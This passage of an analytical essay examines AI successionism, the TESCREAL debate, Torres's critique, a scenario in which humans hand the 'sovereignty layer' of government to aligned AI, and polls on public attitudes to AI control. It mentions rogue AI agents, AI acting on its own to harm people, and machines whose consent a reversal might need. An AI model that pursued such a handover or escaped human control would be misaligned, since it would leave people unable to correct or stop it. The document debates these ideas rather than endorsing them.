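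Kulveit lists other discomforts that successionism could ease, including grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and fear of being on the wrong side of history. Someone who has always believed that technology makes life better may also find it painful to think that this technology won't. Successionists can draw on older ideas to ease all of these. If humans are cruel and destructive, losing them matters less. If AIs deserve moral concern, helping them looks generous, and if the change is inevitable, nobody is to blame. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as more powerful AI approaches.

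Other beliefs could serve the same purpose as successionism. A builder can decide that the risk is small, that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, or that working inside a company is the best way to make it safer. Kulveit regards these as more popular. Musk expressed a version of the last one when he told Isaacson that no individual could stop the race and that taking part might let him steer it. He feared being a boot loader before he owned an AI company and spoke well of the role afterwards, as Kulveit would predict. But AI also became far more capable in the twelve years between, and Musk may instead have changed his mind about what people could prevent.

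Successionism could be true even if the hypothesis is right, since a comforting belief can be correct, and Kulveit set the question of its truth aside when he explained the hypothesis. One reader objected that opponents could tell a similar story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know a hugely important secret. Kulveit replied that questions about value and the far future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer. He added that hardly any philosophers defend the kinds of successionism he had in mind, so the quality of the arguments probably doesn't explain their spread. This is a fair point about people who have never looked at the arguments, but less fair to someone who has read Shiller and agrees with him.

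The idea also predates the situation that is supposed to produce it, since Moravec welcomed machine successors in 1988, when nobody was close to building one. This is less of a problem than it seems, because Kulveit is explaining why an old idea would spread now.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking people who build AI and people who don't about succession and the dangers of AI, then comparing their answers. The invented percentages below show how many in each group might accept human replacement under each of two explanations.

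| Group | If the belief relieves discomfort | If AI simply attracts people who like machines |
|---|---|---|
| Builds AI and thinks it very dangerous | 12% | 6% |
| Builds AI and thinks it safe | 4% | 6% |
| Works elsewhere and thinks AI very dangerous | 2% | 2% |
| Works elsewhere and thinks AI safe | 2% | 2% |

If Kulveit is right, builders who see the danger should be especially likely to hold these views, because only they have a conflict to resolve. But many builders may feel no such conflict. In a survey of 111 AI experts, those who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe.

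But even the pattern in the middle column could have another cause. Among people who think AI is very dangerous, those who would mind extinction most are the most likely to refuse to build it, or to quit. Those who stay would then be more accepting of replacement even if the work changed nobody's mind. To rule this out, researchers would have to survey new employees when they join an AI company and again a few years later. If Kulveit's hypothesis is right, employees who come to see the danger will grow more accepting of replacement while they stay, and less accepting after they leave.

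An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could remind a random half of a group of AI engineers about the risks of their work. They could then give some of the reminded engineers another source of comfort, such as evidence that careful companies make AI safer, before asking everyone what they think of machine successors. If successionism spreads because it comforts people, the reminder should make it more attractive, especially to engineers who received no other comfort.

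## Whether these believers form one movement

People who fear superintelligence and people racing to build it have often gone to the same conferences and taken money from the same investors. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, think both groups belong to one movement. In 2023 they named it TESCREAL, after the initials of seven ideologies, and in April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published their paper about it.

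| Ideology | Central idea | Associated people |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should take humans beyond their biological limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | A largely libertarian transhumanism from the late 1980s, which seeks endless life and growth | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | A singularity is coming, and people should make it go well | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
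| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans should merge with machines and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism (an online community) | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the very distant future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill |

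Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why AI companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task. They consider it a bad goal because engineers can't test a machine for safety if nobody has specified what it is for. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind the goal to Anglo-American eugenics, a movement that sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The organisation Globaia adds in its outline of the paper that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of these views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies.

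The thesis is that the seven groups share people and money, share ideas, descend from eugenics, and want the same posthuman future. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### People, money and ideas

The groups plainly share people. Nearly all the labels fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, although cosmism is a stretch. (Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.)

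Some of them have also funded others. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel through a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Thiel was already funding the institute, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which later organised the open letter asking for a six-month halt to AI experiments.

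But these examples also show that the money has funded people who want opposite policies, so shared investors and conferences are evidence that people know each other, not that they agree. Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, is among the fiercest opponents of the companies that grew out of the same circle. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, and it calls for an aggressive policy response from governments to prevent this.

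James Hughes, a sociologist, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher now at Vanderbilt University, attacked the thesis in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They called the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments" and argued that it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They were still disputing it in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). Hughes has a stake in the matter because he is a transhumanist. His politics are also evidence of the differences among these believers, since he is on the left and wants a futurism that serves it, while the extropians mostly wanted government out of the way.

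It seems unfair to call Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory, because it doesn't depend on a secret plan. The people they name know each other and have said publicly what they want. Disagreement within the groups doesn't refute the argument either. Socialists have always disagreed bitterly, but they still have enough in common for the word "socialist" to be useful.

A more damaging question is how much we can infer from the label. If the seven ideologies form a bundle, we should be able to predict fairly well from someone's belief in one whether they hold the others. That probably works for extropians and singularitarians, but it works badly for effective altruists, many of whom joined to buy malaria nets for poor countries and have no wish to upload their minds. Brennan presses this question in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective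 altruism, and accuses Torres of treating very different philosophies as a single block and taking thought experiments out of context.

The acronym also has no letter for accelerationism or successionism, and two of the most important people here, Nick Land and Richard Sutton, don't fit comfortably under any of the seven ideologies it covers. Marc Andreessen did include the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, according to Truthdig, though he may have meant it as a joke at his critics' expense.

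Torres has since loosened the definition, writing in an October 2026 post that "TESCREAL" is just a name for the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley, and that a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts it. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative, because TESCREAL is now dominant in Silicon Valley by definition. It remains to be found out what the worldview contains and how many people hold it.

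### Descent from eugenics

Transhumanism does have roots in eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and the population policy in his 1957 essay came out of the same concerns. Effective altruism has a much weaker link to eugenics. Its founders drew mainly on Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor, and the rationalists drew on psychologists' research into common errors of judgement.

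Even if a view's ancestry were proven, that wouldn't show the view is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also invented the statistical idea of correlation, and his follower Karl Pearson developed the formula for it that students still learn. That origin is no reason for medical researchers to stop using correlation. The same applies to Gebru and Torres, who make the argument from ancestry. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their own rhetoric to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century, which wouldn't refute them even if the post is right.

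Ancestry can still be a reason to check whether the old attitudes survive, and Gebru and Torres claim that they do. Their claim needs evidence from the present, and there is some. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for and repudiated a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996. His book *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos to raise human intelligence.

These are different kinds of evidence. The email is evidence of prejudice in one man at one time. Embryo selection resembles eugenics in its aim, but American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, mostly without meaningful consent, whereas a couple choosing between their own embryos coerces nobody. Critics can reasonably answer that choices the law doesn't compel may still express contempt for disabled people, or become hard to refuse once everybody else makes them. But that objection is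 to embryo selection itself and doesn't depend on Huxley's membership of the society.

### Torres's objection to "successionism"

The claim that the groups want the same future matters most for the question of supersession. According to Gebru's institute, e/acc and effective altruism hope for nearly identical futures. Torres took the claim further in October 2026, after journalists had begun to write about successionism. Torres complained that the word suggests the only people who welcome the end of humanity are those who want newly built AI to displace us "like an invasive species". Many people in Silicon Valley reject that outcome but would be pleased for humans to turn into digital beings, which might leave no biological humans. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue more and more openly about which kind of extinction is best.

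The complaint about vocabulary is a good one, because a reader who learns that Sam Altman is not a successionist might wrongly conclude that he wants humans to stay as they are. Altman has written that people should merge with machines.

Torres also claims that wanting transformation amounts to wanting extinction. They describe an agenda with two steps, first to create or become a posthuman species and then to replace humanity with it. People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, in which ordinary humans live on beside posthumans. Torres thinks this is "totally implausible" because posthumans would run everything, ordinary humans would be of no use to them, and humans would keep consuming resources that posthumans could use for purposes they thought better.

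This argument is partly right. Humans have wiped out many species without any hostility towards them, by farming the land they lived on. The Neanderthals also disappeared after modern humans reached Europe, and about 2% of most living people's DNA comes from them. But people protect some creatures that are of no use to them, and posthumans who could live anywhere in the solar system would gain little by taking the Earth. Posthumans who began as humans might also have parents and friends among unaltered humans. So human extinction is a serious risk of coexistence, but not a certainty.

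It is also a prediction about what would happen, whereas "pro-extinctionist" describes what somebody wants. A person who favours coexistence may be badly wrong about whether it would last, but that does not make them pro-extinctionist.

### Is transformation extinction?

Suppose the human race changes into something else without anyone being displaced. It is easiest to judge whether this is extinction when the change is slow. If parents in every generation replace 1% of whatever is left of the original human design in their children, less than 2% of it remains after 400 generations, or 10,000 years at 25 years per generation. The people alive then might live for a thousand years in bodies made mostly of metal. No biological humans are left, but nobody has killed anyone, and all parents have raised children who were 99% like themselves.

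Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears by evolving into another. This has presumably happened several times among our ancestors, and nobody mourns them as victims. The table compares this slow change with other ways of reaching a world without biological humans.

| How biological humans disappear | Does anyone die of it? | Can people refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes over 400 generations | No | Yes, in every generation |
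| Everybody uploads within ten years | Everybody, if an upload is only a copy | Only if life stays bearable for those who refuse |
| A rich minority changes and prices the rest out of having children | No, but most families end | No |
| New AI systems displace everyone | Perhaps everyone | No |

All four cases end with no biological humans. Most people would judge the cases very differently, so the absence of humans can't be what makes extinction terrible. Early deaths, coercion and the end of family lines do much more to explain why it is terrible, and the slow change involves none of them. Calling the slow change extinction is correct in the biologist's sense of the word but misleading in the everyday sense.

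Slowness isn't a complete defence, however. If each generation were very slightly less capable of affection than the last, the 400th might feel none, and no generation would have chosen that result or even noticed it. Somebody who defends gradual transformation therefore has to say what must survive it, such as consciousness or love, and how people would notice in time that they were losing it. (Whether human nature itself belongs on that list is a separate dispute.)

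Torres's word fits better when the change is fast, and Torres says people in Silicon Valley hope for fast change, within their own lifetimes. If the change is slow, each generation can look at how its children have turned out and decide to go no further, but if everybody uploads within ten years, there is only one chance to get it right.

### Safety advocates who hope for a handover

The hardest people to place are those who fear uncontrolled AI but hope that superintelligence will one day run the world. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A". *AI 2040* says that the race between AI companies "could easily get us all killed". It predicts that even if a company aligned its systems, a tiny group of people would end up with the world's only army of superintelligences. When they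 announced the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed that it describes what they think should happen, not what they think will. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander wrote small parts of the scenario and explained it on his blog, in a post that gives his own opinions only. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the main steps:

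1. The United States and China agree to joint control of AI chips. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides monitor.
2. In the mid-2030s, developers pause at AI systems about as capable as the best human minds. They keep the systems under heavy guard and set them to work on alignment.
3. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, "we hand over the sovereignty layer of government to them".
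4. Humans keep the policy layer. A president still takes the daily decisions, but aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for no reason or to help with a coup.

Alexander favours the handover because people start wars and break treaties. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes the plan as humans giving machines all the power. That overstates it, since elected governments would still set taxes and run schools. But someone has to decide whether an order is part of a coup, and in this plan the machines do. Whoever can overrule the president on the use of force holds the highest authority in the state, however rarely they use it, so the plan is still a limited handover. Rodriguez and Cox, who are sympathetic, emphasise that everything would stay reversible during the decade before superintelligence. After the handover, reversing it would presumably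 need the machines' consent.

In October, Alexander defended the same hope in a public quarrel with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker, whose *Enlightenment Now* is a standard work of techno-optimism, doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He added that AI systems that are better at translation also tend to be better at sonnets and forecasting, much as abilities go together in people and even in rats. Pinker answered in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), where he separates AI safety from AI doom.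 Both men are optimistic about technology in general, but they disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

The letter also contrasts a future in which scientists get the time and resources to solve alignment with one in which governments permanently outlaw any AI that surpasses people. Alexander thinks the second would leave us with "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres quotes the passage as evidence that Alexander finds a future without superintelligence unacceptable.

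Torres is right about that, and Alexander's post on Plan A helps to explain the grave. He thinks a longer delay makes AI safer but also exposes people to nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics for longer. If such dangers carry a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a delay of fifty years adds a risk of about 5%, which could be well worth accepting if alignment is hard. Over a thousand years the risk reaches 63%. The calculation assumes that people never get better at preventing wars and pandemics without superintelligence. That is rather pessimistic, since in Plan A AI systems no more capable than human geniuses solve most of the world's other problems before superintelligence arrives. Nor is the calculation an argument against a ban that a later generation could lift.

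The post doesn't support Torres's classification of Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. In Plan A, people receive a share of the wealth that AI creates, probably stop ageing, and have a future "among the stars" that superintelligences chart in consultation with human governments. Alexander accepts rule by machines on certain conditions, and in a later essay he went further, preferring to let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose humanity's direction. He agrees with Sutton to that extent, but he wants the machines to serve human welfare, while Sutton thinks it arrogant to hold them to human goals.

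Alexander, though, gives Gebru and Torres some of their best evidence that these believers share a destination. He writes that the safest pace for AI happens to be one that "should satisfy accelerationists", since it would cure cancer by 2035 and make the economy grow faster than Andreessen expects. He differs from accelerationists mostly on how to get there and how likely everyone is to die on the way. Those differences matter a great deal to a government deciding this year whether to restrict AI chips.

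Safety advocates also disagree about where AI development should lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has rejected the suggestion that AI companies silently agree on a handover of control to AI. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using aligned AI to keep misaligned AI in check, but says that this will fail on the current path. Not building superintelligence is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover and is less likely than a handover to end badly.

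## Whether the public shares these views

In the October 2026 post attacking the AI 2040 plan, Torres wrote that "approximately 8.3 billion" people, nearly everyone on Earth, don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. Pollsters rarely ask about that, but they do ask how fast AI should develop, who should control it, what it will do to humanity and which changes to the human body people would accept. Each answer tests a different part of Torres's claim. Most of the polls cover only the United States.

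### Few people want AI to go faster

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace about right. Most Democrats (76%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54%) answered "too quickly".

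Anyone who wants the fastest possible AI development presumably thinks it is now too slow, so at most roughly 8% of Americans agree with accelerationists about AI. The real share is probably much lower, since someone waiting for a cancer drug could give the same answer without having heard of accelerationism.

Other pollsters got similar results. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% held this view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten registered voters think the use of AI is moving too quickly and 6% think it is moving too slowly. Fox found people over 65 more likely than people under 30 to think AI was moving too fast, while AP-NORC found more concern among the young. Fox asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC about its development,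 which may explain some of the difference.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most people who want AI to slow down don't want it to stop, even though most Americans in its poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released twelve days later, respondents chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. 47% said the companies should slow down, while 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

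Support for stopping looks much higher when pollsters don't offer a milder alternative. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved AI safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. The institute campaigns for a pause, so its figures should be treated with care, but its result could differ from Quinnipiac's without any bias, because people who would settle for a slowdown can also approve of a pause if asked about one.

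The usual argument against slowing down, that China would get ahead, doesn't persuade most Americans. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought competing with China should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't see why another country's AI programme should make Americans less humane about their own.

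The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned.

| Date | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

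Pew worded the 2021 question a little differently. Almost all the change came in the eight months after December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2026 AI systems went from writing passable essays to leading a good part of AI research, yet the share of people who were more concerned hardly moved. People seem to have made up their minds early and rarely changed them as AI advanced.

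Some people may now hold their views more strongly without having changed sides. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

Danaher defines techno-optimism as a view about technology in general, so a person can be grateful for vaccines and washing machines and still think AI companies should slow down. This evidence therefore doesn't show that most Americans oppose technology.

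### People want humans in control but distrust the humans

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters of every age and party want companies to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down. The institute is an advocacy group, but its result on this point agrees with AP-NORC's.

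People can tell a pollster that human control is important without giving anything up, so questions that involve a trade-off are better evidence. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted a human and an AI together. Another 14% wanted only the human, which under the question's assumption means accepting more mistakes. In the same poll, 80% were unwilling to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and schedule, and 15% were willing.

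Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved at all, while 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole. The researchers weighted an opt-in online sample to resemble the population, so the exact percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample, but the margins are very large. Competition could push a bank to drop its human loan reviewers, so most Americans seem to object to one of the steps by which control might pass to machines.

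They object more directly to superintelligence. In late September 2026 the public-affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed letting companies build it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of the opposition may depend on that expectation, so voters who came to believe in a reliable off switch might drop their objection. Of the technologists who have published their hopes, Mustafa Suleyman, who wants AI to stay "subordinate", is probably closest to what these voters would accept.

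People who want humans to stay in control don't necessarily trust those who would hold it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI doing harm by itself. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. Supporters of handing control to machines could appeal to this distrust, since Scott Alexander's case for a handover starts from how badly human rulers behave. But people who distrust politicians won't necessarily trust a machine, particularly one built by companies whose leaders they also distrust.

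### Many expect the worst

The public agrees more with these movements about what will happen. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in late October 2025 how likely five predictions were to come true at some point. The margin of error was 3.1 points.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
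| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| Advanced AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

A majority of Americans said they expected AI to destroy humanity, but their answers don't fit together well. If 61% thought AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it would become too intellectually advanced to control, at least 24% must have thought both were likely. A few of them may have had a consistent picture in mind, such as a vast number of machines with human-level intelligence. More probably, many people considered each prediction separately and agreed that it sounded possible.

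The published results for these predictions also include no "not sure" answer, although 13% gave that answer when Yahoo/YouGov asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. Some people who didn't know may therefore have chosen "somewhat likely". The 20% who found the destruction of humanity very likely are a better estimate of how many people firmly expect it.

Wording makes as much difference to questions about worry. Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while a separate YouGov survey found only 41% concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. "Could potentially threaten" is much weaker than "will cause the end of", and "AI" is easier to imagine than "a technology". Quinnipiac also published its poll after weeks of news about rogue AI agents.

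In an earlier YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but more were concerned when the question named AI, or certain other threats, as the cause. These answers are logically inconsistent, because the end of the human race includes its end by AI. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A specific story is easier to picture, so it seems more likely than the general event that includes it.

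People can also worry about outcomes they think are unlikely. Someone who gives human extinction a 2% chance has good reason to be very concerned, so Quinnipiac's 73% can't be read as a forecast.

A gloomy forecast is not a sign of successionism either. A successionist who expected humans to die out would also approve of that outcome. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, only 10% thought AI would have a mostly positive effect on humanity, against 47% who thought it would be mostly negative, and none of the 10% may have been among the 53% who expected destruction.

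Some people also believe that nothing can stop AI. The Future of Life Institute refers to the "perceived inevitability" of advanced AI in its summary of American opinion. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects driverless lorries to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He and Richard Sutton would agree that AI will keep advancing whatever most people want, but Sutton concludes that people should embrace it, while Theusch is worried. The public therefore shares the movements' predictions much more than their hopes.

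### Changing people instead of replacing them

Opinion on transformation depends a good deal on what the technology is for. In its November 2021 survey, Pew also asked whether widespread use of three enhancements would be good or bad for society.

| Enhancement | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic exoskeletons that give manual workers greater strength | 33% | 24% | 42% |
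| Gene editing to cut a baby's risk of serious disease | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| Brain chips that let people process information much faster | 13% | 56% | 31% |

The brain chip was the only one that a majority rejected, and 78% said they would not want one for themselves. It is also the most relevant to the idea that machines will supersede humans, because Vitalik Buterin's and Ray Kurzweil's views of the future both rely on links between brains and computers.

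Support was much higher for using the same technology as medical treatment. In that survey, 77% favoured brain chips that would help paralysed people to move, and 64% favoured them for treating age-related mental decline. People currently support such technology mainly for treatment, not enhancement, but this distinction may be hard to maintain because a chip that restores a failing memory might work even better in a healthy person. People who accept it for their parents could later find it odd to refuse it for themselves.

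In a 2013 Pew survey, 56% of Americans said they would not want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 38% said they would. Yet 68% thought most other people would want the treatments. The answers might have been different if Pew had specified youthful health throughout, since some people probably imagined spending the extra forty years in poor health.

Mind uploading is so unfamiliar that the percentage of people who approve of it would mean little. In 2018 the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied what sort of person approves of it. People who knew more science fiction were more favourable, while people who cared a lot about purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned it more. So the intuition that uploading defiles a person may put some people off before they consider whether the copy would be conscious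 or would still be them.

Some Americans fear that AI is already changing people, even without brain implants. In a July 2025 survey, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked the public the same questions it had earlier asked experts. The public was more likely to worry about AI's effect on certain human capacities and behaviours. The questions covered the willingness to think deeply, the ability to act independently, and people's sense of identity and purpose, among other things. A transhumanist could reasonably answer that these are losses, whereas enhancement is supposed to add abilities. But to accept that answer, worried people would have to trust the makers of brain implants to improve human abilities when they think chatbot makers have failed to do so.

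The public has also been slow to accept machines as companions. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 78% thought it unacceptable to form a deep emotional bond with a chatbot companion, and 8% thought it acceptable. Moravec's comparison of robots to offspring relies on a feeling of kinship that most people seem to find wrong, at least towards current chatbots.

### Using AI is not endorsing it

Many of the same people nevertheless use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used one every day. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports an Ipsos poll in which 63% of Americans agreed that AI products made them nervous and the same percentage expected to use AI tools more, so at least 26% must have agreed with both.

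An accelerationist could argue that people show what they want by what they do, and that people who complain about AI to pollsters still use chatbots to write their emails. The argument has some force against the claim that people find AI useless, since 85% of those in the Yahoo/YouGov poll who had used a chatbot found chatbots helpful.

But people who use a chatbot may only think it is worth using for some tasks. Somebody can find it excellent for recipes and still not want it to decide who gets parole. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI by February 2026, but 58% trusted it little or not at all.

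Some people use AI because they have to. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults had jobs that required it. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, says people adopt AI because it is useful and convenient, but also because they are expected to.

Free choices can add up to a result that everyone dislikes. If a hundred people apply for one job, each can use AI to write a more polished letter, which improves that person's chances as long as the others write their own. Once all hundred do it, nobody has an advantage and the employer can no longer tell the applicants apart. Every applicant might vote to ban AI letters and still use one until the ban took effect. Their use of AI shows only that nobody wanted to be the one applicant without it.

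This matters for supersession because a handover through competition depends on people using the machines, whether or not they approve. Machines could end up making most important decisions in a country where nearly everyone tells pollsters that humans should make them. Polls are therefore poor evidence about whether a handover will happen, but good evidence about whether the public would consent to it.

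### Warmer views in China and India

Many people outside the West like AI much more than Westerners do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in China and India are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. They therefore probably overstate national enthusiasm, but that can't explain the whole 44-point gap.

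The view that AI products do more good than harm is closest to a modest techno-optimism about the products people have now. It does not imply agreement with the singularity, accelerationism or successionism. For example, a farmer in Bihar can get useful crop advice from a phone without having any view on whether machines should replace humans.

Such answers may also reflect trust in whoever controls AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the Fox News poll, 63% of American voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it. If Indians like AI partly because they expect their government to manage it, they like it as something under human control. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require its output to uphold "core socialist values" rather than letting machines choose their own.

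The Rutgers researchers found a similar pattern within the United States. In late 2024, when a Democrat was president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, with a Republican in office, the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. The parties may have swapped places because the government changed. The technology also changed a great deal in that time, but that wouldn't explain the reversal.

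One survey does suggest substantial support outside the United States for giving AI seats in parliament. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Madrid published the answers of 2,769 people in 11 countries to a question about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to the respondents' data. Among respondents, 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese people supported the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it.

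That would be a partial handover. The respondents were ordinary people with no connection to Silicon Valley. The question also proposed removing some politicians, which many voters would welcome regardless of who replaced them. The samples averaged about 250 people per country, and the survey took place before most respondents had talked to a capable chatbot. Even so, it is evidence against the view that practically no one wants machines to hold any political power.

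### Whether practically nobody wants machines in charge

None of the polls described here included a question on whether machines should replace humanity, or whether human extinction would be acceptable if better beings followed. An experiment published in 2019 by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber came closer by asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone was greater than the difference between losing nobody and losing 80%. So for most people, the worst thing about extinction was the number of deaths.

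The result changed when the researchers altered the story. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half of participants found complete extinction uniquely bad in this sense. When participants read that a surviving humanity would have a very long future, better than today in every way, about three-quarters did. So even a gentle end to humanity, of the kind Shiller proposes, would strike many people as a great loss. But a successionist could object that participants were not given the option of leaving that future to machines. Since many Americans doubt that AI will ever have experiences, it is hard to guess how participants would have answered.

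Torres's claim is partly true because of how it is phrased. People who have never thought about superintelligence, who must make up a large part of humanity, don't want it to take over simply because they have no wish about it either way. Polls can test only the separate claim that people would reject machine rule if asked, and American polls support that claim by wide margins.

Polls can't support a claim as strong as "approximately 8.3 billion". Rounded to one decimal place, that figure allows for about 50 million people, or 0.6% of the population, to disagree. Polls aren't accurate enough to distinguish 0.6% from zero or from 3%, because a few people always misunderstand a question, click at random or answer as a joke. In 2013 a pollster found that 4% of American voters said they believed that shape-shifting lizard people controlled the world. Scott Alexander named this kind of noise "Lizardman's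 Constant". The 3% who would rely on AI alone to read their scans could be almost entirely noise.

The 15% who would accept an AI supervisor are too many to dismiss in this way. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 36% supported letting the military use AI to select targets, although 51% opposed it, as did young adults by 69% to 24%. Support for limited machine authority is therefore fairly common, even in a country that dislikes the general idea. Most people who would take orders from a scheduling program would probably be horrified by a machine government. Torres's claim holds up much better for replacement and a complete handover than for limited authority over particular tasks.

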